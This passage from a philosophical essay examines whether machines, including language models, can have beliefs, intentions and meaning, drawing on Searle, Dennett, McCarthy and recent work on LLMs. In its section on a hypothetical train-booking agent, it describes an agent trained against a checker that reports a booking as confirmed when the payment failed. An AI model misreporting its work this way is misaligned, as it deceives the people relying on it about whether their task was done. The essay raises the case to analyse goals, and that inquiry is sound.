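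This large majority shares Searle's verdict on the room, but many of them may not accept his argument. Churchland and Churchland, for example, share the verdict but reject his third premise. In the same survey, 39% of those who answered a question about other minds accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems will be conscious, while 27% rejected it or leaned against it. The most popular account of what intentionality depends on, with 35%, was a causal or teleological one, which a machine might satisfy. Many respondents therefore probably think the room lacks something that another machine could have. They answered in 2020, before chatbots based on language models became widely used, so the figures are a poor guide to what philosophers now think about such chatbots.

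### What the argument leaves open

The story shows that someone can carry out every step of a program for conversing in Chinese without understanding Chinese. Anyone who says that a system nevertheless understands *because* it runs such a program needs an argument beyond the fact that it gives the right answers. The door counter example supports a stronger conclusion for states that are about particular things in the world. If a program leaves open whether a state is about customers or lamps, the program alone cannot give the state either content. So strong AI, in the extreme form that Searle attacked, is probably false for thoughts about hamburgers, though the man's ignorance of Chinese is not the best reason to think so.

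Searle held that machines can think, because humans are machines and they think, though people often take his argument to show that no machine could. He also thought that an artificial machine with neurons enough like ours could think, and that Martians with quite different chemistry might. One critic had objected that engineers might eventually build devices with whatever causal powers intentionality requires. Searle did not dispute this, but said that it changed the subject from programs to machines in general. Ten years later, he said that whether thinking systems must be biological was "up for grabs".

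Searle also added the premise that brains cause minds, and inferred that anything else that causes a mind must have causal powers at least equal to a brain's. Similarly, he said, an electric engine must match a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. People know what to measure in an engine, but Searle never specified the corresponding power of brains, except as the power to produce mental states. His condition therefore does not help anyone test whether a machine has that power.

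Besides its program, a real computer has a physical makeup, perhaps a training history, and connections with people and things. A researcher could accept all four steps of Searle's argument and still find that some of these other features give a particular language model beliefs.

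## Can a machine's content be its own, and must it be conscious?

Searle thinks a computer's symbols have only derived intentionality. If a program prints "hamburger", the word is about hamburgers because the people who wrote and use the program speak English. Dennett replies that by this reasoning people have no intentionality of their own either.

### The vending machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, describes a drinks machine with a device that accepts US quarters. A quarter puts the device into a state he calls Q, and the customer gets a drink. Some worthless metal discs also produce Q, and those cases count as mistakes. The device detects quarters because its makers and users want it to accept quarters and nothing else. Nothing inside it makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters-or-discs.

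Suppose someone ships the device to Panama. Vending machines cannot tell Panamanian quarter-balboas minted between 1966 and 1984 from American quarters, because American mints struck them from the same stock. The device is now correct when it accepts a quarter-balboa and mistaken when it accepts an American quarter. Nothing inside it has changed, but state Q, which used to mean that an American quarter was present, now means that a quarter-balboa is.

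Dennett holds that when the meaning changes depends on why the device is in Panama. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could detect balboas, it is right the first time it accepts one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, and later ones acquire a meaning once people rely on the device. Some cases may have no definite answer, but this hardly matters for a vending machine.

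Dennett expects Searle and Fodor to accept all this for the machine but not for people. He imagines Jones, who knows horses, travelling to a planet of "schmorses", which look just like horses but belong to a different species. Jones sees one and thinks "horse". He may be wrongly believing that it is a horse, or rightly believing that it is a schmorse. Dennett's opponents hold that there is a fact about what Jones believes, even if nobody can discover it. Dennett thinks Jones is like the vending machine. The meaning of his state depends on its function, and if that function fits both interpretations, no deeper fact decides between them.

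### The survival machine

Dennett's other example is about where content comes from. A woman wants to see the year 2401 and can do so only by hibernating in a capsule. A fixed shelter could not move out of the way of a new motorway, so she puts the capsule inside a giant robot. Since she will be unconscious, the robot has to find energy, anticipate dangers and make its own plans. It may have to bargain with other people's robots. To do this it will probably need to monitor its own inner states, and it could then report on them. It may take up projects that last a century, and another robot might persuade it to abandon its passenger.

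If no artefact has intentionality of its own, the robot's apparent beliefs and plans have only the content they derive from its job of protecting its passenger. The biologist Richard Dawkins had described people in a similar way, as survival machines for their genes. Natural selection built human bodies and brains because they helped genes to persist, though people can pursue goals that do nothing for their genes, just as the robot can neglect its passenger. Dennett concludes that if the robot's content is derived, the content of people's beliefs and plans is derived too.

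Dennett argues that real thoughts could get their content from genes, even though genes do not want or mean anything. He accepts that evolution has no foresight and represents nothing, but it can still favour a design for one reason rather than another. Many animals, from fish to humans, have nerve cells that respond to patterns whose left and right halves match. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg suggested that, before people built churches and bridges, almost the only such pattern in nature was another animal facing the viewer. The cells therefore signal to a fish, roughly, that something is looking at it. Dennett thinks there is no exact answer to whether they represent a predator, either a predator or a mate, or just matching halves, and that human thoughts can be indeterminate in the same way.

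### Searle's answer

Searle finds it hard to take seriously anyone who denies the difference between real and as-if intentionality. He quotes a pharmacology article that calls the gut "a highly intelligent organ" with a "decision making ability", and doubts that anyone could treat its decisions as like the brain's. If there were no difference, he argues, a falling stone would want to reach the centre of the earth, and everything would have a mind.

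Jafarov thinks this is unfair to Dennett, who had discussed a similar case, that of a lectern. Physics already explains why a lectern stays put, so it adds nothing to say that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett thinks we cannot predict what people, animals and chess computers will do without attributing beliefs and desires to them. This answers the objection about the stone, although Searle would still deny that an attribution's usefulness makes it true.

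Part of the dispute is over what "derived" means. Jafarov points out that a sentence derives its meaning from people who assign it one, while human thought derives from genes only in the sense that evolution produced it. A girl may inherit her nose from her father, but it is still her own. So human content can be original in Searle's sense even if Dawkins is right. Searle also held that Darwin had removed purpose from biology, and that a heart has a function only relative to somebody's interests. If so, natural selection has no purposes for human thoughts to inherit.

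Jafarov's point seems right, but it does not show that there is a deeper fact about what Jones believes. It may also support the claim that a machine's content can be its own. Nobody assigned meanings to most of a language model's activations. Developers chose how to train the model, and researchers later had to find out what the activations responded to. If those activations have content, they did not get it the way the vending machine did. Dretske, who sided with Searle about existing computers, told Dennett that an artefact could acquire original intentionality by learning, though it could not have any when first made. Dennett replied that if learning can provide content, natural selection can provide it for unlearned states.

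Searle and Dennett also disagree about evidence, so they could agree about everything the survival machine does and still disagree about whether it has beliefs. Searle relies partly on what people know about their own thoughts, while Dennett denies that people have any special authority about what their thoughts mean. Searle also uses outside evidence, and is sure that his dog has experiences because of how it behaves and because its eyes, ears and skin work much like his own. If neuroscientists found a brain process that people have exactly when they are conscious, he would want them to look for it in snakes and mites, and the results could change his mind about whether an animal is conscious. Dennett would presumably not deny beliefs to a robot with all the right abilities just because it lacked that process.

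### The connection principle

Searle has a further reason to doubt that a machine could have content without being conscious. He accepts that people have unconscious beliefs, such as a sleeping man's belief that Denver is the capital of Colorado. The fatty coating around the man's nerve fibres is not conscious either, but only the belief is mental. Searle explains the difference by his *connection principle*, which says that every unconscious intentional state is one that could in principle be conscious. He argues for it in seven steps, which come down to these five:

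1. An intentional state represents things under some aspects and not others. A man who knows no chemistry can want water without wanting H₂O.
2. No facts about his behaviour or his neurons, described as such, amount to his wanting it under one aspect rather than the other.
3. While he is in a dreamless sleep, his brain contains only neural states and processes.
4. He still has beliefs and desires then, and they still have their aspects.
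5. So these states can have their aspects only because his brain is able to produce conscious thoughts that have them.

Searle calls the way a state represents its object its "aspectual shape". He does not require that a person can actually bring a belief to mind, since repression or brain damage might prevent it. The belief can still have the capacity to become conscious, just as bleach can still whiten shirts when nobody can open the bottle.

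Ava's belief about the Morning Star supports the first step. It is less obvious that something as simple as a fish's symmetry detector represents anything under one aspect rather than another, but Searle could take this as a reason to deny that the detector has content.

In support of the second step, Searle says that anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O. Asking the man which he wants would not help, because an observer would still have to know what he means by "H₂O". This argument slightly underrates behaviour. If the man is thirsty but refuses a bottle labelled "H₂O", his refusal is some evidence about how he thinks of water. But he might also refuse because he distrusts bottles, so Searle is probably right that behaviour alone leaves room for rival interpretations.

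The claim about neurons is more doubtful. Ludwig (1993), in *A Dilemma for Searle's Argument for the Connection Principle*, gives it two readings. The first is that nobody can deduce the aspect from a description of the neurons. That may be true, but the neurons could still be enough to produce a state with that aspect, even in a sleeping man, and consciousness would not be needed. The second is that the neurons are not enough to produce such a state. If this holds for all neurons, it contradicts Searle's view that brains cause conscious thoughts. If it holds only for the neurons behind unconscious states, Searle has assumed what he set out to prove.

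This objection seems to defeat the argument as Searle gives it. Ludwig still accepts the connection principle, but he thinks a better argument for it would start from what makes an unconscious state belong to one person rather than another.

Even if the neurons were not enough, something other than consciousness might supply the aspect. On a role theory, a desire for water could differ from a desire for H₂O because it leads to thoughts about taps and rivers rather than molecules. Ludwig suspects that Searle may have failed to imagine any alternative. *Consciousness and the first person* also rejects the assumption that only conscious states have an aspect in themselves, and traces it to the idea that a state must be conscious to belong to someone's point of view.

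Another difficulty is that an ability to produce something need not resemble what it produces, just as bleach need not be white. Schröder (2010), in *Token-identity, consciousness, and the connection principle*, objects that a state does not keep its aspect merely by being able to become conscious, as it does by actually being conscious. This matters for explaining what people do. In one of Searle's examples, a hypnotist tells a man to crawl around on the floor after he wakes. The man does so and says he may have lost his watch. Searle accepts that the man is really acting on an unconscious intention. But if the intention's aspect exists only in conscious thoughts that the man is not having, it is hard to see how it can explain his crawling. Prata, in *A teoria disposicional de Searle e o problema da causação mental inconsciente*, concludes that Searle's argument is incompatible with unconscious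 mental causes.

### What does "could be conscious" mean?

Fodor and Lepore, in *What Is The Connection Principle?*, argue that Searle has not found a version of his connection principle that is both plausible and worth disputing. Many linguists believe that speakers unconsciously use rules of grammar that they could not state. If the principle requires only that someone could consciously have a thought with the same content, these linguists can accept it, because they think about the rules consciously themselves. Fodor and Lepore add that a pill that let people introspect the rules would not refute the linguists' theories.

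Searle must therefore mean that the very same state could have been conscious. Fodor and Lepore test this with words on the tip of the tongue. People who can't recall a word often guess others with the same first letter and number of syllables, so some representation of the word seems to be active already. When they recall the word, its representation has very different effects. A state's kind depends partly on its effects, so the conscious state may be a new one rather than the old one made conscious. Fodor and Lepore compare a whisper and a shout, which can have the same content, though perhaps the whisper could not have been a shout. They admit that this objection is technical, but anyone applying Searle's principle to a brain, let alone a machine, must first answer it.

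In *Consciousness and accessibility*, Block suggests that few cognitive scientists care whether Searle counts deeply unconscious states as mental, as long as those states represent something. But Searle's argument, if sound, would also show that they represent nothing, so the dispute is about more than the word "mental".

### What the principle would mean for machines

Searle considers a zombie, a being that behaves like a person but could never be conscious. Its makers could program it to say "I want water, but I don't want any H₂O". Searle holds that nothing would make it true that the zombie meant water by "water". He bases this on Quine's argument about rabbits and rabbit parts, which he thinks fails for people because they are conscious. A chatbot that could never be conscious would be in the same position.

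Researchers who could see inside the chatbot might find one state that connects "water" with drinking and another that connects "H₂O" with molecules. Searle would say that no description of these states amounts to an aspect. But he says the same about neurons, which he thinks are enough to produce conscious thoughts that have aspects. Ludwig's objection therefore applies here too. Someone who thinks the chatbot's states could not be enough needs a reason other than the gap between describing states and describing aspects.

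The connection principle does not rule out machines with content, because it does not say which machines could be conscious. Searle himself imagines engineers who know enough about the brain to build conscious robots for a production line. The robots do good work but are miserable, so the engineers replace them with unconscious ones that behave the same way. If the principle is true, only the miserable robots had beliefs about their work, and nobody could discover this by watching them.

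### Experience as the source of content

Other philosophers have developed the idea that conscious experience is the source of all content, usually under the name *phenomenal intentionality*. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued in 2002 that thinking has an experience of its own. Hearing "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about making visits is a different experience from hearing the same sounds as a remark about receiving visitors. They say that thinking of a rabbit likewise differs in experience from thinking of undetached rabbit parts. If so, people have the determinate thoughts that Quine denied them. On their view, a brain in a vat with the same experiences as Ruth would share much of the content of her thoughts, but it could not think about her door, because that also requires a connection with the door.

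The example of the relatives shows that understanding a sentence in a new way can change what it is like to hear it. It does not show whether the understanding or the experience comes first. The experience might change because the listener has understood the sentence differently, in which case something other than the experience would have to explain the understanding.

Angela Mendelovici uses colour to argue that theories based on tracking assign the wrong content. An experience of a blue cup seems to represent a simple quality spread over the cup's surface, but it reliably tracks a complicated way of reflecting light. A defender of such theories can answer that an experience may represent a way of reflecting light without revealing what that property is, just as someone can think about water without knowing any chemistry.

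Uriah Kriegel accepts that unconscious states can have content, but only because an ideal interpreter would attribute it to them. He thinks interpreters need conscious experience, whose content does not depend on interpretation. On his view, a machine that was never conscious might have states with content, but that content would be derived.

These theories still have to explain why experience gives rise to content. Fodor and Lepore complain that Searle gives no more reason to think content requires potential consciousness than to think it requires a certain relative humidity. Searle adds to the difficulty by holding that pains are conscious but represent nothing. If he is right, consciousness is not enough for content, and some further feature must distinguish thoughts from pains.

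Unconscious perception raises the opposite problem. Some people with damage to the visual cortex say that they see nothing in part of their field of view, but they can often point to a light there when experimenters press them to guess. This condition, blindsight, seems to involve a state that represents where the light is. The state guides the hand and can be wrong. Searle would say that states of this type are usually conscious and that the damage prevents this. That may be true of blindsight, but it is a poor account of the early stages of ordinary vision. The brain works out depth partly by comparing the images from the two eyes, and nobody is ever conscious of the comparison. Searle and Mendelovici can say that the brain represents nothing at that stage, but then they need another way to describe the error when the comparison leads someone to misjudge a distance.

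Dennett's *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1993) treats consciousness as an advanced phenomenon that depends on simpler kinds of intentionality. The evidence from vision fits this view at least as well as it fits Searle's, which puts consciousness first. The evidence is not conclusive, because it shows that unconscious states function in many ways as representations do, and a defender of phenomenal intentionality can deny that this is enough for content.

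### Content without deciding about minds

Researchers could study a machine's content before they know whether the machine is conscious, by attributing to it what Chalmers calls *generalized propositional attitudes*. These include a program's models and goals, as well as map-like states whose content may not fit into a sentence, such as a mouse's representation of its surroundings. Chalmers expects researchers to replace "belief" and "desire" with more precise categories over time. He also mentions Eric Schwitzgebel's "belief*", which redefines belief to avoid questions about consciousness.

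This seems sensible for many practical purposes. An engineer who wants to know whether a system is aiming for war can look for a state that steers its plans towards war, and that state would be just as dangerous if the system felt nothing. But the approach does not answer Dennett's question about what determines content. Suppose a thermostat next to a lamp reads 75 degrees while the rest of the room is at 60. The reading is wrong if the owner wants to know how warm the room is, but right if she wants to stop the lamp from overheating. As with the vending machine, what the thermostat represents depends on somebody's purposes. What a trained network represents might instead be determined by its training.

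Recent work on language models often leaves consciousness aside in this way, as Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) and Coelho Mollo and Millière (2026) do. Searle's approach also has supporters. Quillette's *Do Androids Dream?* (2025) holds that his ideas about intentionality and the Chinese room show how AI computation differs from human thought.

A defender of phenomenal intentionality could accept everything that researchers find out about how a model's states respond to the world and guide its output. She would say that the states track things without meaning anything, and she need not predict different behavior from the model than her opponents do. Part of their disagreement is therefore about what to call "content". But she also thinks that only conscious experience could make a system's state represent rain rather than the forecast, while her opponents think that the relations researchers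 find could do so.

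## What would conditions of satisfaction require of a machine?

Researchers who leave consciousness aside still need to know what a machine's inner states would have to do to count as beliefs, desires or intentions. Searle wrote his account for people and did not turn it into a test for machines. Nor would he have accepted that passing such a test was enough, since he thought a being that could never be conscious has no intentional states. But much of what he says is about how states relate to one another and to the world, and a machine's states could be related in the same ways. His account yields six requirements:

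1. The machine's states can be wrong or unfulfilled by a standard of its own, not just by its users' standard.
2. The same content can occur in different modes, with different effects.
3. If content and world do not match, a belief tends to change, while a desire tends to make the machine change the world.
4. An intention causes the action, and does so by way of its content.
5. A state has its conditions of satisfaction only together with many others.
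6. The machine has abilities that let it apply its states to particular situations without consulting further rules.

### What the requirements mean

A parking meter that runs fast overcharges drivers, but this is a mistake only by the town's standard. Dennett would say the same of the drinks machine in his example. Whether training can give a machine a standard of its own depends on which theory of content is right.

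To illustrate the other requirements, suppose Ruth asks an AI agent to book her a seat on Friday's 9.15 train to Lyon. The agent is a language model connected to other software. When the model outputs a command, such as one to search a timetable, the software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model processes next.

Ruth's request and a report that the job is done have the same content, that she has a ticket. An agent that could not tell them apart might stop work as soon as she asked. If it turns out that she has no ticket, the agent should drop any belief that she has one, but its goal of getting her one should lead it to try again. An agent that responded to every failed payment by changing its record to "paid" would do neither. This requirement covers only what usually happens, since a sensible person also gives up a goal once the last train has left.

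An intention has to bring about the right result through its content. Suppose the agent writes a plan to book the 9.15, and the plan is so long that the booking software crashes. When the software restarts, it repeats Ruth's previous order, which happened to be for the same train. The plan caused the booking, but its content made no difference, because Ruth would have ended up on the 9.15 even if the plan had named the 10.15.

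In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, McCarthy (1979) proposes a similar test. He calls a machine's output a deliberate action if different intentions would have led to a different output. He adds that this makes sense only within a theory that lets one vary the intentions and keep everything else fixed. For example, two ski instructors may disagree about whether a pupil fell because he had not bent his knees, and a film can settle the matter because they share a theory of skiing. If McCarthy is right, an observer needs at least a rough theory of how a machine works before saying it did something intentionally.

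*Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) illustrates with an example how states depend on one another. If someone tells a model that Lu is a professor of French history, it may add that Lu teaches students, holds office hours and reads French. It may also state, without any evidence, that Lu teaches at Harvard. Attributing that belief to the model can still help predict its other answers, such as that Lu's office is in Cambridge. But if the model's answers about Lu were radically inconsistent, the attribution would predict very little.

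The last requirement comes from Searle's Background. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind*, he describes a man who orders steak and fried potatoes and takes for granted, without saying so, that the steak will not arrive encased in concrete. Ruth likewise does not tell the agent to buy only one ticket, or to buy it for this year. *Intentionality and Background* (Negru, 2013) contrasts Searle, who ties intentionality to biology, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who explained it through the body's skills in dealing with the world. Both argued against the view that the mind works by following formal rules. A language model gets its abilities from training, so it may satisfy Searle's requirement without the body that Dreyfus called for.

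### McCarthy's thermostat

Searle once asked McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. In a passage reprinted in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), McCarthy answers that it has three: that the room is too hot, too cold, and just right. Searle presents this as his favourite exaggerated claim about computers, but McCarthy had worked out the case in some detail. His thermostat turns the heating on when the room is a degree colder than the setting, turns it off when the room is a degree warmer, and otherwise leaves it alone. McCarthy also attributes to it the goal that the room should be OK, but no beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

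McCarthy admits that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he chose the example partly as a provocation. He calls an attribution legitimate if it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps people understand, predict or repair the machine. When his own house was too hot upstairs, the question was whether the upstairs thermostat wrongly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat wrongly believed the water was cold. Neither belief was at fault, because the problem was a stuck valve. McCarthy does not think complexity matters most, noting that cars are more complex than thermostats but harder to attribute beliefs to.

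A thermostat minimally meets two of the requirements. Its setting and its reading can have the same content, that the room is at 20 degrees, but they have different effects. A setting of 20 and a reading of 17 turn the heating on, and swapping the two values turns it off. If the room cools, the reading falls to match the room, but the setting stays the same and the heating warms the room to match it. Direction of fit is a weak test on its own because any device with a sensor and a target will pass it.

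The thermostat does much worse on dependence between states. McCarthy observes that its beliefs are all independent of one another and treats this as a reason to call them consistent, but Searle could treat it as a reason to deny that they are beliefs. McCarthy also accepts that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence we use to state its belief belongs to our language and not to the thermostat.

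Very simple machines also leave more room for rival interpretations. McCarthy compares belief attribution to solving a cryptogram, where two solutions almost never fit unless the message is very short. A thermostat is like a very short message. McCarthy offers a second description of it, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it is unclear which is better.

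### A chess program and a booking agent

A traditional chess program keeps a record of the board, works through possible moves and replies several turns ahead, and scores each resulting position. It then plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. The program treats a position in which it has won a rook differently depending on whether that position is the current one, one it is evaluating, or one it is choosing moves to reach. Its states also depend closely on one another, but they are all about chess. If someone knocks over the pieces, the program's record stays the same until someone types in a move. It is hard to say whether that record is about the wooden pieces or only about an abstract game.

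| Requirement | Thermostat | Chess program | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standard of its own | Doubtful, since the owner decides what counts as a mistake | Doubtful, since programmers chose winning as the aim | Possible, if training can supply one |
| Same content in different modes | Only temperatures, as reading or setting | Positions, as actual, considered or aimed at | Apparently, since it handles requests and results differently |
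| Response to a mismatch | The reading follows the room, and the furnace changes the room | The record follows the moves typed in, and the program looks for another way to win | Often tries again, but may report a success that did not happen |
| Action caused by content | The setting controls the heating, with no choice of means | Yes, within the game | Yes, if changing the plan changes the booking to match |
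| Dependence on other states | Almost none | Close, but only about chess | Broad, though sometimes inconsistent |
| Background of ability | Switching the heating on and off | Searching and scoring | Broad abilities from training, but no body |

The agent does best on this list, but it is harder to say what its goal is. Its goal might be for Ruth to have a ticket for the 9.15. In training, an automatic checker gave agents a high score if their final message reported the booking as confirmed. Ruth wants to reach her sister in Lyon by lunchtime. The table compares four possible outcomes.

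| What happens | The agent's goal | Score the checker would give | Ruth's wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent books the ticket and the train runs | Fulfilled | High | Fulfilled |
| The agent books the ticket, but a strike stops the train | Fulfilled | High | Unfulfilled |
| The payment fails, but the agent reports the booking as confirmed | Unfulfilled | High | Unfulfilled |
| The payment fails and the agent reports this, but Ruth's sister buys her a ticket for the same train | Fulfilled | Low | Fulfilled |

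In the last case, the agent's goal is fulfilled, but any intention it had to do the booking itself is not. Ruth's intention to shut the door was likewise unfulfilled when the draught shut it.

A high score does not show that the agent has achieved its goal. Training adjusts the weights in ways that tend to raise the score, but this need not produce any state that is *about* the score. Natural selection similarly shaped animals that have no thoughts about genes. If every payment in training went through, the checker would have equally rewarded an agent whose goal was to get tickets and one whose goal was to report bookings as confirmed. If a payment later fails and the agent still reports the booking as confirmed, it has achieved its goal only if that goal was to make such reports. Someone who defines an agent's goal as a high score cannot say that it scored well but failed to achieve its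 goal.

Ruth's wish has its own conditions of satisfaction, and the agent may represent them without sharing her goal. McCarthy asked when one could properly say that a machine knows he wants a reservation to Boston and could give him one, but won't. On Searle's account, the machine would need at least a belief about what McCarthy wants and goals that lead it to do something else.

### Must a believer know that it can be wrong?

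Davidson set a stronger requirement in *Thought and Talk* (1975). He argued that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken, and that this requires the concept of belief. He later supported the argument with the example of a man who thinks he has a coin in his pocket and finds none. Davidson held that the man is surprised only if he realises that what he believed was false. He thought creatures learn the difference between what someone believes and what is true by communicating with one another, and concluded that creatures without language have no beliefs.

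An obvious objection is that this excludes infants and animals. The philosopher Norman Malcolm described a dog that chases a cat, loses sight of it and barks up the wrong tree. We would naturally say that the dog believes the cat is up that tree. Most young three-year-olds fail false-belief tasks, so on Davidson's view a child who goes to the cupboard for her chocolate may not believe that it is there. Davidson replied that attributing beliefs to an animal can be the best available way to explain its behavior, even if the animal has none. People who do not know how a heat-seeking missile works might explain its movements in the same way.

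This reply is consistent, but the argument from surprise does not establish Davidson's demand. A dog that finds its bowl empty can look again, sniff around and stop expecting food. To do this, it needs a state that changes when it turns out to be wrong, but not a thought about that state. McCarthy treats beliefs about beliefs as a further ability, which most machines lack and which a program will need to work out what it doesn't know and where to find it. Davidson's demand seems to fit this ability better. A booking agent that could represent its own record as possibly mistaken would have a reason to check with the railway company.

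Language models write fluently about the possibility of being wrong, so Davidson's demand might exclude the dog but not the agent. Whether the agent meets the demand depends on whether a model means what it writes.

### Can a machine mean what it writes?

Suppose Ruth tells a friend, "It is raining." On Searle's account, which *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning* summarises, she intends to produce those words, and she also intends them to have a condition of satisfaction, namely that it is raining. An actor who says the same sentence to test a microphone intends only to produce the words. Producing the words is already the condition of satisfaction of Ruth's first intention, so Searle describes meaning something as imposing conditions of satisfaction on conditions of satisfaction. *What is Language?* (Searle, 2009) adds that standard accounts of language leave out commitment.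 Someone who seriously says that it is raining is committed to its being true. If the agent means its message "Your ticket is booked", it must intend that message to be true only if there is a booking.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that models have no such intentions and that their sentences therefore have no literal meaning. To show that meaning requires intentions, they imagine that Sita sees something in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so they think she is talking about a cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, which suggests that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend this to all words, arguing that marks have no meaning by themselves and that a speaker's intentions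 determine which language's conventions apply. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in British English but only footwear in Canadian English.

These intentions need not be conscious or explicit. Sita has one if her thought about an animal leads her to say "bat". But Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that models have even intentions of this kind. A model first breaks text into pieces that often do not match units of meaning, and gives "bat" the same code whichever kind of bat is meant. The same kind of network can also process proteins or brain scans, so nothing in its design marks its input as language. Since training rewards only the prediction of text, they conclude that a model could at most intend to predict the next piece of text.

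The argument for this second premise is weaker than the case of Sita. A model starts with the same code for "bat" in every sentence, but the activations it computes from that code also depend on the surrounding words, and could differ between a story about caves and one about cricket. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it developed states that tracked the board. What training rewards does not settle what a system represents or aims at, just as the checker's score does not settle the booking agent's goal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about randomness is stronger. Software usually picks each piece of text partly by chance, so a model may give contradictory answers to the same question, in which case it is doubtful that either answer expresses a belief.

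Even if models have no intentions, their sentences might get their meaning from the people who wrote the training text. Lederman and Mahowald note that a photocopy of a text is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing. They also imagine a program that replaces the names in sentences with other names, turning "Shakespeare was born in 1564" into "Plato was born in 1564". The new sentence is false but meaningful, because its words come from people and the program preserves its grammatical form. A program that picked words at random might produce the same sentence by luck, which they compare to sand blown by the wind into the shape of a sentence. They think language models are more like the name-swapping program, because models trained on intelligible text reliably produce intelligible text, and models trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

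Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that a photocopier preserves what an author meant, while a model does not. They imagine a community that uses the same sentences as English speakers but gives them very different meanings. A model trained on that community's text would end up with the same weights, so they conclude that models respond only to statistical patterns and not to whether anyone can understand the text. But a photocopier would also treat pages in the two languages alike, and they accept that photocopies have a meaning. Their argument is stronger for ambiguous sentences that nobody has written before, since no author's intention determines which kind of bat such a sentence is about. In their view, readers give the model's words an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced them. Readers can still learn from the words, for example that bats can fly.

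Lederman and Mahowald themselves raise a difficulty about names that a model makes up. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, to choose a historical figure, invent an unrelated name for that person and give true facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction against the Reign of Terror. The name apparently refers to Robespierre, but that reference cannot have come from training text if nobody had used the name for him before. They also suggest asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters and name its parts, which did not exist until the model drew them.

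They consider four groups of people whose intentions might give such names their reference. The intentions of people who rate models' answers during training probably do not, since models without such training seem likely to manage the task too. The developers might intend a model's words to refer, but another team could build the same model just to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only one model produced meaningful names. The person who wrote the prompt might have the right intention, but a random text generator could have produced the same prompt. They find readers the most promising group, but a theory based on readers' intentions counts too much as meaningful. If frogs evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before wet days, listeners could learn about the weather from them, but the croak would not be the English word.

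If models have intentions, there is a simple explanation of how "Marion Starlight" could refer to someone. On a standard theory of names, someone introduces a name by intending to use it for a particular thing, and the model could have done this. Lederman and Mahowald count this explanation as some evidence that models have beliefs, desires and intentions, at least as interpretationists understand them. They also have some sympathy with the view that most of a model's text gets its meaning from people, but that its invented names refer to nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's position implies that "Marion Starlight" never referred to anyone, and that a reader who guesses Robespierre has only found the person who best fits the clues.

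Two of Robespierre's allies, Saint-Just and Couthon, also served on the Committee and died with him. A model might produce suitable clues without having settled on any of the three men, in which case the riddle had no right answer when it began. Or a state about Robespierre might have been present from the start and shaped each clue, as Searle's account of intentions would require. An interpretationist would ask whether the model would accept "Robespierre" and reject "Saint-Just" however the conversation went. To test Searle's requirement, researchers would look for a state about Robespierre before the first clue, alter it, and see whether the clues change to fit someone else.

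## Does treating language models as believers predict what they do?

If a model believes that a patient probably has kidney disease, it should give the disease a high probability, recommend a test, and accept a bet on the result at fair odds. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, used such connections between answers to examine whether attributing beliefs to models helps predict what they do.

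### One number behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical cases, the model read a patient's profile from an American health survey and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. Other cases came from Werewolf, a game in which some players are secretly werewolves and the rest try to identify them. The model read what one player knew and judged whether another was a werewolf. In the scientific cases, it read about a social-science experiment and judged whether the average result would be higher under condition A than condition B.

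The model answered 16 prompts about each case. Three asked how likely something was, and thirteen asked for a yes-or-no decision. One of the decisions was simply whether to screen the patient, or its equivalent in the other domains. The other twelve came in three framings, with four versions of each. For example:

- Threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%.
- Cost: decide whether to screen, if missing a case is four times as bad as screening a healthy person.
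- Bet: accept or decline a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

If a bet gains 4 points when the disease is present and loses 1 when it is absent, its average gain is 4*p* − (1 − *p*) points, where *p* is the probability of disease. This is more than zero only if *p* is above 1/5, so for anyone who wants the best average result, deciding whether to take the bet is the same as deciding whether *p* is above 1/5. For a bet that gains *r* points or loses 1, the threshold is 1/(*r* + 1).

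Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single hidden number, *z*, lies behind a model's 16 answers about a case. It is between 0 and 1, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no prompt *j*, they link it to the model's choice by the formula:

logit P(yes to prompt *j*) = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*), where β*ⱼ* > 0 and logit(*p*) = ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))

The value of *z* varies from case to case, but α and β depend only on the prompt. Together they set a threshold, the value of *z* at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no. A higher β makes its answers change more sharply around that threshold. Suppose the threshold is 20%. If β is 4, the model says yes 90% of the time when *z* is 0.3, and 4% of the time when *z* is 0.1. If β is 1, the figures are 63% and 31%, so its answers depend much less on what it supposedly believes. When a prompt asks for a probability,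 the method assumes that the model's answers scatter around *z*.

In this formula, a higher *z* can only make a yes more likely, and *z* has to account for every connection between the answers to a case. Without these restrictions, a good fit would mean nothing, because one number could encode any sixteen answers, for instance in its decimal places.

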